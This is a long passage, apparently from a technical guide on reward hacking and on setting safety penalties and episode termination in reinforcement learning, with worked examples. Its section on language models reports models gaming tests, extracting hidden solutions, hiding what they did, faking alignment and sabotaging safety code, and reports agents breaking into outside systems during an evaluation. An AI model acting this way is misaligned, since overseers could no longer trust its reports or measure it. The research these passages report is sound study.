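The researchers trained agents on each proxy and judged them by the true reward. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In some tests they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and usually better on the proxy. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size and the true reward fell sharply.

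| Task | What the researchers wanted | What they rewarded | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a highway | short commutes, little acceleration | high average speed | stopped the self-driving cars before they joined |
| COVID-19 restrictions | good health and economic results at low political cost | health and economic results only | imposed restrictions earlier |
| Insulin | low expected cost, including hospital visits | low health risk | gave more insulin, at a higher total cost |
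| *Riverraid* | a high game score | surviving for a long time with little shooting | flew better and usually scored more |

To illustrate the highway case with invented numbers, suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second while an eleventh waits on the slip road. If it never joins, the average speed of the eleven cars is 27.3. If it joins and they all slow to 25, the average is 25. The reward is therefore higher when the car never joins, even though its passengers don't reach their destination. Larger networks learned to keep the cars waiting, while smaller ones let them join.

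The COVID-19 and insulin agents hacked their rewards only if one accepts the researchers' choice of true reward. The larger COVID-19 network kept both the use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. Its fault was that it imposed restrictions before the public could see much illness, which may be politically damaging. The larger insulin network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which some patients would consider worth the extra money. The three traffic failures are stronger evidence of reward hacking, since few people would defend a policy that leaves a car on the slip road.

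In most cases, agents exploited the proxy even though it was strongly correlated with the true reward. The correlation was usually lower after training, but still high. A designer could therefore confirm that average speed and short commutes go together in ordinary traffic and still get the highway failure. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

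These experiments used small networks by today's standards, and rewards that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. Skalse and colleagues wrote in the same year that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. By 2025, language models were exploiting rewards and tests that their developers had intended to be sound.

### Language models and their tests

When developers train a language model to write code, they usually use passing a set of tests as a proxy for correctness. A model can pass by solving the problem, but it may also be able to change the tests or copy a stored answer. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had used both of these shortcuts.

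In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, Anthropic researchers examined what else a model learns when such exploits earn reward. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in other tests, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims and by trying to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training corrected its behaviour in conversations but not when it worked on tasks as an agent.

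One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer led to the other misbehaviour. The researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that these effects can occur but doesn't measure how often they do.

If an exploit earns a training reward, the learning algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat it. An evaluation score normally leaves the model unchanged, and people use it only to measure how well the model performs. Cheating in an evaluation may reflect habits from earlier training, but its immediate effect is a wrong measurement. In *CoastRunners*, the game score was both the training reward and the benchmark result, so the boat scored better than humans on the benchmark without finishing the race. Knox's advice is to keep the task's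 own reward separate and use it to judge the policy, which would have exposed the problem if that reward was for finishing.

Cheating can distort a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

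METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

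| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon at the first rate and well within it at the second.

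METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports that the resulting estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Its report also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

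Misbehaviour during an evaluation can also do harm outside it. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### Demonstrations, human feedback and better scores

OpenAI's 2016 post on *CoastRunners* suggested several fixes, including having the agent imitate people, since nearly all human players would try to complete the course. Later experiments support imitation only if the designer stops using the score as a reward.

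In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) first trained an agent to imitate human players, then let it continue learning from the game score. The best human demonstration in *Road Runner* scored 20,200. The agent beat that score, and after 36 million steps it performed about as well as an agent trained without demonstrations. According to the paper, agents in this game typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that looks nothing like human play. The paper does not report whether this agent used the exploit, but the human examples evidently did not keep its score within the human range.

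In one simulated task from *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), agents trained with human demonstrations found and exploited a bug that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The demonstrations had helped the agents start earning reward, but the reward still determined what they learned afterwards.

An agent that only imitates people has no incentive to pursue the score instead of the goal, but it also cannot use the score to improve. In experiments by Hester and colleagues, pure imitation did worse than the human player in all 42 games. In a boat race, a designer might accept a slower boat that finishes, but the choice is harder if the aim is to outperform people.

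OpenAI also proposed human feedback, and suggested that a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. That is plausible because the error was so easy to see. But a reward learned from human judgments is itself a proxy, and it can be wrong wherever people misjudge what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent playing Atari games optimised a learned reward that the researchers had stopped updating. The predicted score rose, but the actual score was low.

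Saunders and colleagues tried a more direct kind of human control on *Road Runner*. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and blocked any action that was about to kill it on the first level. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate those decisions and take over. At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, it learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not classify this unusual position as dangerous, so the agent could die there and replay the level.

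The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without any supervision. Human feedback greatly reduced the exploit but did not eliminate it, and the researchers had to notice the failure first. They could do so because they were counting deaths separately from the score, which alone would have suggested that training was going well.

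The remaining option is to write a better score. A designer can fix a known exploit this way, for example by rewarding the boat for finishing, but the approach is less reliable against exploits that nobody has found yet. To repair the Lego reward, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They point out that designers can easily miss such a condition.

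Even a sensible reward can fail if the environment has a bug. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting much, and larger networks generally learned to fly well. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the rest of the simulation continued, so they survived without flying anywhere. Fixing this requires changing the simulator or adding a separate reward for moving forward.

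A designer can also limit how far the agent optimises an imperfect score. In another *Riverraid* experiment by Pan and colleagues, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell with more training. Stopping training when the true reward peaked would have produced a better agent. To find that peak, the designer needs a measure of the true reward that the agent is not trained on, and has to check it often, because the abrupt changes in the traffic experiments came with little warning.

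## Ending the episode with a penalty when someone is at risk

If a designer knows in advance that some outcome is unacceptable, such as a robot hitting a person, the usual approach is to subtract a safety penalty from the reward and end the episode when that outcome occurs. Ending the episode means the agent loses whatever reward it would have received afterwards. People often call the combination "the penalty", but the two parts work differently, and a designer can use either without the other.

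### Separating the penalty from the termination

For the delivery robot with R = 10 and c = 0.1, the safe route returns 9.0. The table shows what the short route returns, depending on what follows a collision.

| After a collision | No penalty | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives on and delivers | 9.6 | 9.35 |
| The episode ends | 9.1 | 8.85 |

With a penalty of 5, the safe route is better only if the collision also ends the episode, in which case any penalty above 2 is enough. If the robot can continue to the goal after a collision, the short route returns R − 4c − 0.05P, and the safe route is better only when P exceeds 120c, which is 12. The two thresholds differ by 10, the goal reward that the robot forfeits when the episode ends. A penalty of 5 may therefore deter more in a program that ends the episode at a collision than a penalty of 10 in one that lets the robot continue.

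Whether the agent forfeits later reward also depends on how the learning program records the collision. If the program records it as a truncation, it adds back an estimate of the reward that would have followed, so the penalty again has to provide most of the deterrent.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, in effect tested the penalty alone. They trained simulated walking and running robots, and every safety violation, such as a fall, ended the episode. They removed the alive bonuses so that the task reward would not already favour staying upright. An algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly as theirs but had more violations during training.

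### When termination deters and when it attracts

Let V be the return that the agent could expect after the unsafe event if the episode continued. Ending the episode replaces V with 0, so the event costs the agent

P + V.

Ending the episode with a penalty of size P also removes V, the return the agent would expect from continuing. This strengthens the deterrent when V is positive but weakens it when V is negative. If V is below −P, the agent gets a higher return by causing the accident.

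Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and show that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0. If no reward is negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, but if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 is therefore enough to reverse its behaviour.

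*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) relies on the loss of future reward to deter a driving program from major infractions. The car earns a point for each per cent of the route it completes, and any major infraction ends the episode. Without discounting, a car that would otherwise finish loses 70 points by crashing after 30% of the route, but only 5 by crashing after 95%. The delivery robot, by contrast, has most to lose just before it arrives, because its goal reward all comes at the end. A designer who relies on forfeited reward has to check how much the agent would lose in the dangerous parts of the task.

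The attracting effect also occurs in driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalises lack of progress, the car may crash to avoid the penalty for waiting, just as the delivery robot may hit a wall under a high step cost. This depends on the crash ending the episode. If the episode continued with the car still stuck and penalised for the delay, crashing would only add to the total penalty.

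### Why a potential function cannot replace the penalty

Giving the places beside people a low potential, to keep the robot away from them, does not change which route is optimal. Suppose P is 0, so the short route returns 9.1 and the safe route 9.0. The designer sets the potential to −5 beside a person and 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 5 points when it approaches someone and gets them back when it moves away. It also gets them back when it hits the person, because final states must have a potential of zero. The returns stay at 9.1 and 9.0, so the short route is still optimal.

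If the designer leaves the potential at −5 after a collision, the robot does not recover the 5 points, and the safe route becomes better. This is the same as a safety penalty of 5. Potential-based shaping cannot replace such a penalty, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the designer wants to change it. Once the task's own reward includes a large enough penalty, a potential can help the robot learn sooner to keep its distance.

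### Deciding what counts as unsafe

The simplest trigger is contact. Abouelazm and colleagues found many driving rewards that subtract a fixed amount for a collision and nothing otherwise. Such a reward treats a scrape at walking speed like hitting a pedestrian at full speed. Some designers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, or use the damage caused, which a simulator can calculate but a real car usually cannot. Another formula depends on the car's speed v at impact:

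penalty = x(v² + 0.5),

where x is a constant. If v is in metres per second, a collision at 10 costs about 22 times as much as one at 2. The review found no industry standard that defines safety in a form suitable for a reward function, so each research group makes these choices for itself.

Other triggers end the episode when there is danger but before any contact. Distance is easy to measure, but cars in a slow queue can be close together without much danger. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. But two cars travelling close together at the same speed have no finite time to collision, even though the rear car may be unable to stop in time if the front one brakes hard.

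For walking robots, the usual trigger is a fall, which the designer has to define in terms a program can measure. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) uses a body height below 0.7 metres, among other signs. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), which trains a robot with wheels on its legs, counts it as fallen when more than five wheel joints are higher than the hip joints. It also ends the episode when a hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second, to prevent dangerous leg swings. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ends the episode if the robot's main body touches something, but only lowers the reward if a knee or shin does.

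Designers can also end the episode only after a violation has lasted for some time. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which trains a simulated car, ends the episode after 1 second of driving off the road or 3 seconds in the wrong lane, so a brief swerve around an obstacle doesn't end it. The reward also subtracts 20 for every step in the wrong lane. Without that deduction, the car could use the wrong lane without penalty for just under 3 seconds at a time.

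### Stopping at the harm or at a warning sign

A trigger based on how close the agent is to a person can end an episode before anyone is hurt, which matters most when training in the real world. It also gives the agent more frequent feedback, since near misses are more common than collisions. But the agent learns to avoid getting close, so closeness has to be a good predictor of harm.

Suppose the designer ends the delivery robot's episode whenever it comes within a metre of a person. On the short route, this happens on the last step in 20% of trips, including all those that would have led to a collision. The short route then returns 7.6 on average, even without a penalty. If the robot never comes that close to a person on the safe route, that route returns 9.0 and the robot prefers it.

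Now suppose the safe route passes a bench near the address, so that the robot harmlessly comes within a metre of someone on the last step of 25% of trips. The returns become

- 0.75R − 0.25P − 10c = 6.5 − 0.25P for the safe route;
- 0.8R − 0.2P − 4c = 7.6 − 0.2P for the short route.

The short route is now better whatever the penalty, and a larger penalty increases its advantage. If nothing stops the robot a metre from people once it is in use, it will hit a person in one delivery out of twenty. The designer could fix this by also accounting for the robot's speed, since slowly passing someone on a bench is less dangerous than cutting across a person's path.

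### When harm can no longer be avoided

Some warning signs appear too late to prevent harm. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their example is a car that has not reached a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time.

For instance, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 2 seconds and 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead and neither can get out of the way, the state is irrecoverable. Only an earlier decision to slow down could have prevented the collision.

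The designer only has to specify the unsafe states. Marking the irrecoverable ones too would require knowing exactly how the car responds to its controls. During training, the low value of a collision spreads backwards to the states that lead to it, including the irrecoverable ones, and the agent learns to avoid them. However, an agent that learns only from its own experience normally has to cause some collisions first.

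Thomas and colleagues reduced violations by having their program learn a model of how the robot moves and practise on short imagined sequences. In the model, an unsafe state lasts for ever and brings a penalty at every step. They assume a limit on how many steps can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the harm, though the designer need not know what it is. The imagined sequences should ideally be longer than this limit, and theirs were 10 steps long. A car that makes ten decisions a second and takes 2 seconds to stop would need about 20 steps, but errors in the model accumulate as the sequences get longer. On four simulated robots, the method performed at least as well as several safety methods without such a model, with a fraction of their violations.

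The form of the penalty still matters in an irrecoverable state. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 metres per second instead of 15. A fixed penalty followed by termination is the same in both cases, so the car has almost no reason to brake. The penalty based on speed at impact is five times as large at 15 as at 6.7, so it gives the car a reason to brake even when a collision is certain.

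### What the agent does not learn after the episode ends

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue for ending the episode at the first violation. An ideal policy never breaks the rules, so the agent does not need to know how to continue afterwards. Assuming that actions have no random effects, they prove that if the reward on termination is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original task with a strict limit on violations. A policy that breaks the limit earns only what it collected beforehand plus the termination reward, which the designer can set low enough to make any safe policy better.

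Stopping early also saves time, because the agent does not explore places it should never enter. In one type of task with 1,000 states, 400 of them forbidden and impossible to leave, the worst-case bound on the reward lost during learning is about 1.7 times as high if episodes continue. On three simulated walking robots, both algorithms tested learned to walk only when episodes ended early.

Ending the episode early limits how much of its environment the agent sees. In a maze surrounded by lava, an untrained agent that moves at random soon touches the lava and returns to the centre, so it rarely reaches the outer parts. A standard algorithm found a safe way to the target in only 2 of 10 trials on each of two mazes, one easy and one hard. Sun and colleagues added a network that summarises the agent's last few steps, to help the agent apply what it had learned in familiar places to new ones.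 This version succeeded in all 10 trials on the easy maze and 8 of 10 on the hard one. Starting each episode in a random place also lets the agent see more of the maze.

A delivery robot that has just knocked someone over should stop and stay still, but if every collision ended its training episode, it has no experience of what to do next. The same problem arises if episodes end whenever the robot gets too close to someone. It may learn to keep a metre away from people without ever learning what to do when someone steps inside that distance.

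Ending the episode also limits how much harm the reward can reflect. After the first collision, further collisions add no penalty, so an accident that injures several people is penalized no more than one that injures one. Harm that doesn't end the episode goes unpenalized too. If only contact ends it, a robot that forces people to jump out of its way still receives its full reward.

Early endings can also distort safety measurements. A robot that falls after 50 steps has less time to break other rules than one that walks for 1,000, so it may appear safer. To prevent this, *LOCU* (2026) runs every test for a fixed number of steps. If the robot falls, the program freezes the robot's state and reward for the remaining steps.

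### Penalties used in practice

The published penalties vary widely, as do the rewards with which they have to be compared.

| Agent | What ends the episode | Penalty | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Jaeger and colleagues | any major infraction | 1 for a collision or red light, otherwise 0 | 100 for completing the route |
| Car, *Dreaming Across Towns* | collision, or staying off the road, in the wrong lane or too slow for too long | 500 per collision | 200 for reaching the goal |
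| Humanoid, *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* | low body height, joint angles beyond their limits, or falling | 1 | up to 3 per step for matching the commanded speed |

For the humanoid, the deterrent is almost entirely the future reward it loses when the episode ends. If γ were 0.99, earning 3 points per step forever would be worth 300, so a penalty of 1 would be negligible. In "Dreaming Across Towns", the collision penalty is larger than the goal reward, so deterring the car depends much less on how much reward it has left to earn.

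Jaeger and colleagues keep their penalty small so that an untrained car gets more reward for setting off than for standing still. A car that always crashes after completing 5% of the route earns 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 0 it gets for not moving. With a penalty of 50, standing still would be better until the car could complete more than half the route. For less serious faults, such as speeding, the program reduces the reward for progress and lets the episode continue, so the car can break a minor rule to avoid a collision.

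Their final program scored 64 on a test that combines progress with a deduction for infractions, while two earlier reinforcement-learning programs scored 22 and 7. It was trained on far more data than they were, so the simple reward does not account for the whole difference. The researchers also compared their reward with a more detailed one under equal conditions. When the algorithm learned from 256 steps at a time, it scored 34 with the detailed reward and 21 with the simple one. With 1,024 steps at a time, it scored 2 with the detailed reward and 38 with the simple one. A reward based mainly on progress and termination gives the algorithm less guidance, but it can work better when there is enough data for each update.

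*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) protects an untrained car in another way. It limits the collision penalty to 20 points or half the reward the car has collected so far in the episode, whichever is smaller. An untrained car therefore loses little by trying, but a car that crashes before collecting any reward receives no penalty.

### Termination in proportion to the violation

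Ending the episode at every violation becomes impractical when there are many rules. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits on its joints, contacts and posture. An untrained robot always breaks at least one, so it would never earn a reward if any violation ended the episode.

Their method, constraints as terminations, gives each violation a probability of ending the episode:

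δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation),

where p is the highest probability allowed for that limit and the fraction cannot exceed 1. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the program uses the highest δ. It does not actually stop the robot at random. It multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ and lets the robot continue, so the agent still learns how to recover.

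For example, the robot should not apply a torque (turning force) of more than 3 newton metres at any joint. Suppose it applies 3.6, the largest recent violation was 1.2 above the limit, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its current and future reward. If it does this for ten steps in a row, it keeps about 26% of the reward it could earn afterwards.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for dangerous events, such as the robot's body or knees hitting something. For most other limits, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and has to be more careful later. The method has no separate penalty, so it needs rewards that are never negative. If future rewards were negative, reducing them would make violations attractive.

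In simulation on flat ground, the researchers compared the method with stricter versions and with another constrained method, N-P3O:

| Method | Total reward | Time spent over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at any violation | 0 | – |
| p = 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The real robot then had to climb stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Its success rate was only 42.5% when it had to climb the stairs sideways, and it often didn't try. In another version, failing to follow the speed command also counted as a violation, so the robot lost future reward if it didn't try. That version succeeded on the sideways stairs 85% of the time and on all the obstacles 91% of the time, but it exceeded the torque limit more than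 three times as often.

Other researchers soon applied the method to robots that handle objects while walking, as in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), and to a legged robot for work on the Moon. A later lunar study, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), reports no violations of its strictest limits in 5,000 simulated episodes. The robot broke most of the softer limits less than 6% of the time, but it broke a velocity limit 11.58% of the time. According to the paper, some violations are expected when the probability of termination is below 1, and this velocity limit also conflicted with the speeds the robot was told to reach.

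*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which trains a spacecraft to catch and steady a tumbling object, points out that using only the highest δ prevents several small violations from adding up to an overwhelming one, so a designer can add a new limit without adjusting the others. Under the same rule, an agent that is breaking one limit badly receives no extra penalty for breaking another slightly.

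*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCap, a method that can end an episode before a joint reaches its limit. The probability of termination starts to rise when the joint reaches 70% of that limit. With this threshold, simulated robots exceeded the limit on upper-body acceleration in 0.10% of steps, compared with 0.16% with a threshold of 90%. With a threshold of 50%, training collapsed and the figure rose to 3.5%.

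On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, DeCap's upper-body commands changed less than half as fast as those of a robot trained with constraints as terminations (0.10 against 0.27 radians per second). The early warning explains only part of this, because DeCap also had much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, while the other robot had the loose leg limits for its whole body. In simulation, DeCap without the early warning reduced this rate from 1.63 to 0.83, and adding the warning reduced it to 0.65.

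*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* provides a theory for methods of this kind. It treats 1 − δ as the probability of surviving a step and proves that adding a constant to every reward strengthens the incentive to survive, as an alive bonus does. It also shows why these methods cannot in general enforce a limit on total harm. Suppose each violation halves all future reward, and the agent has 100 points still to earn. The first violation takes away 50 points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. After several violations, the agent has so little reward left to lose that the penalty barely discourages further ones.

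## How large a safety penalty must be, and what it does to learning

The break-even penalty for the delivery robot is easy to work out because the example gives the length and risk of each route. The designer of a real robot rarely knows either, so several research groups have derived penalties from less detailed information, such as the range of the rewards and the longest time that can pass between a mistake and the harm it causes. Their results apply to the optimal policy, which training does not always find. A penalty that is large enough in theory can still stop the agent from learning the task.

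### A bound from the best and worst rewards

Thomas and colleagues compare the highest return an agent could collect on its way to causing harm with the lowest return it could get by staying safe. If the lowest safe return is still higher, the optimal policy never causes harm.

Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and let H be the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the harm. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step for ever. On the way to harm it earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C, so its return is at most

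[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). Staying safe is therefore better whenever

r_min > r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ,

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Losing C at every step forever adds up to a discounted loss of C/(1 − γ), measured from the first lost step. A program that ends the episode can subtract that amount from the reward once, as the safety penalty P.

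Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. If harm follows within 10 steps, C must exceed 0.106, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. The agent can earn at most 9.56 discounted points before the harm, and discounting reduces the penalty to 90.4% of its value by then, so the single penalty must exceed 9.56/0.904, or about 10.6. If harm can take 100 steps, C must exceed 1.73 and the single penalty 173, because the agent can earn up to 63 discounted points first and the penalty keeps only 37% of its value.

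| Longest time to harm | Penalty at γ = 0.9 | Penalty at γ = 0.99 | Penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 steps | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | about 376,000 | 173 | 105 |

For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 100 steps last only ten seconds. If the required penalty is unreasonably large, the designer can often reduce it by raising γ, as long as learning stays stable.

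The bound also changes if the designer adds a constant to every reward. Subtracting 1, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, raises the penalty needed for harm within 10 steps from 10.6 to 110.6. The extra 100 points are the discounted total of losing 1 point per step for ever, which the agent could escape by causing harm. Adding 1 to every reward makes the bound negative, so no penalty is needed. The alive bonus in the standard Hopper task works this way.

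### Tasks with random outcomes

The proof assumes that the designer can list the unsafe states, that the agent follows an optimal policy and that actions have no random effects. The designer must also choose a value for H. Overestimating H is safe but makes the penalty larger than necessary. With γ = 0.99, using 100 steps when 10 would be enough makes the penalty 16 times as large.

A more serious problem is that randomness can make the formula's penalty too small. If the delivery robot has a deadline of 8 steps, only the short route arrives in time, and the rewards range from −0.1 to 9.9. With γ = 0.99 and H set to 4, the length of the short route, the formula gives a penalty of about 51, but deterring the robot from that route takes about 198. The formula is based on the robot receiving the penalty every time it does something unsafe, and on this route it receives the penalty on only one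 trip in twenty.

For random outcomes, the designer has to divide by the difference in risk. Suppose a risky policy earns G more than a safe one before any penalty, and causes harm more often by a probability Δ. Without discounting, the safe policy is better when

P > G/Δ.

Without a deadline or a penalty, the short route earns 9.1 and the safe route 9.0, so P must exceed 0.1/0.05 = 2 to make the safe route better, as before. With the deadline, the safe route earns −0.8, so P must exceed 9.9/0.05 = 198. A rarer accident also needs a larger penalty. If the robot has no deadline and the risk on the short route is 0.5% instead of 5%, P must exceed 0.55/0.005 = 110 rather than 2.

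In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random environments. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the agent will cause harm with probability at least p however well it behaves afterwards, and they look for a penalty C that makes every such action worse than every action below the threshold. The sketch does not work as written. To isolate C, they divide by qγᴴ − p, where q is the probability that the harm comes within H steps. Their definitions require q to be no larger than p, so the divisor is negative and the inequality reverses. No positive C satisfies the original condition. Correcting the algebra would not solve the problem, because an action with a risk slightly above p can be almost as safe as one slightly below it, and the penalty needed to separate them grows without limit as the difference in risk approaches zero.

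### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, deal with randomness by including the difference in risk in the formula. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as the environment allows, whatever rewards the task itself gives within a known range. To bound it, they use two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that a policy can take to reach an end state. The controllability, written K here to avoid confusion with the cost C, is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of harm. An earlier version of the theory set the penalty to

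P = (r_max − r_min) × D/K.

This is a cautious version of G/Δ. A risky policy can earn at most (r_max − r_min) × D in extra reward if the reward range includes 0, and it raises the probability of harm by at least K.

In a simple example, states numbered 0 to 11 form a chain, with an unsafe state at 0 and the goal at 11. The agent starts in state 1 and can move one place left or right, with no randomness. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that moving into state 0 gives −P. Walking to the goal returns −10 and stepping into the unsafe state returns −P, so P must exceed 10. The formula also gives 10. The range is 1 (from −1 to the 0 earned after finishing), the longest walk is 10 steps, and K is 1 because each policy either certainly causes harm or certainly does not.

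Discounting lowers the penalty required in the chain. At γ = 0.99, the step costs of the walk add up to 9.56 instead of 10. If the goal were 500 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed only 99.3 instead of 500, because the discounted step costs can never add up to more than 100. The bound based on H is about 101 for both chains, because it assumes that a safe agent might incur a step cost of 1 for ever, whereas here the step costs end when the agent reaches the goal.

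The earlier version also made the stronger claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's value makes the optimal policy unsafe for every choice of task rewards. A goal reward gives a counterexample. If reaching state 11 earns 20 points, walking to the goal returns 10, and the agent has no reason to step into state 0 even without a penalty. But the formula gives 200, because the goal reward widens the range of rewards.

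| Task | Penalty needed | Formula's value |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, no goal reward | more than 10 | 10 |
| Chain, goal reward of 20 | none | 200 |
| Delivery robot, no deadline | more than 2 | 2,000 |
| Delivery robot, deadline of 8 steps | more than 198 | 1,600 |

A designer who made the same mistake would think the delivery robot takes the short route at P = 5, but it actually takes the safe one. A penalty below the formula's value can fail for some task rewards, but not all.

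By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had replaced the exact value with a lower and an upper bound. They also proved that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large environment. For the delivery robot without a deadline, the penalty can still be calculated by hand. The task that most favors the short route would give a reward of 9.9 at every step of that route and −0.1 at every step of the safe one. The short route then returns 39.1 − 0.05P and the safe route −1, so the penalty P must exceed about 802. That is less than half the formula's 2,000, but far more than the 2 that the actual task requires.

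A designer who will use one robot for many tasks may want a penalty that works for all of them, but for a single known task, the Minmax penalty is likely to be much larger than necessary. The theory also covers only unsafe events that end the episode, and assumes they are all equally bad.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask when a penalty gives exactly the same result as a strict rule against failure. They divide the states into those from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, called the viability kernel, and those from which it cannot. Their main theorem states that a finite penalty is enough under four conditions:

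- actions have no random effects;
- rewards are bounded and discounted;
- failure is permanent;
- once the agent has left the viability kernel, failure follows within some fixed number of steps, T.

Every optimal policy for the penalised task is then safe, and it is also the best of the safe policies. In simplified form, the penalty has to exceed

[r_max(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_low] / γᵀ,

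where V_low is the lowest value of any state in the viability kernel, assuming that the agent behaves as well as it safely can from there.

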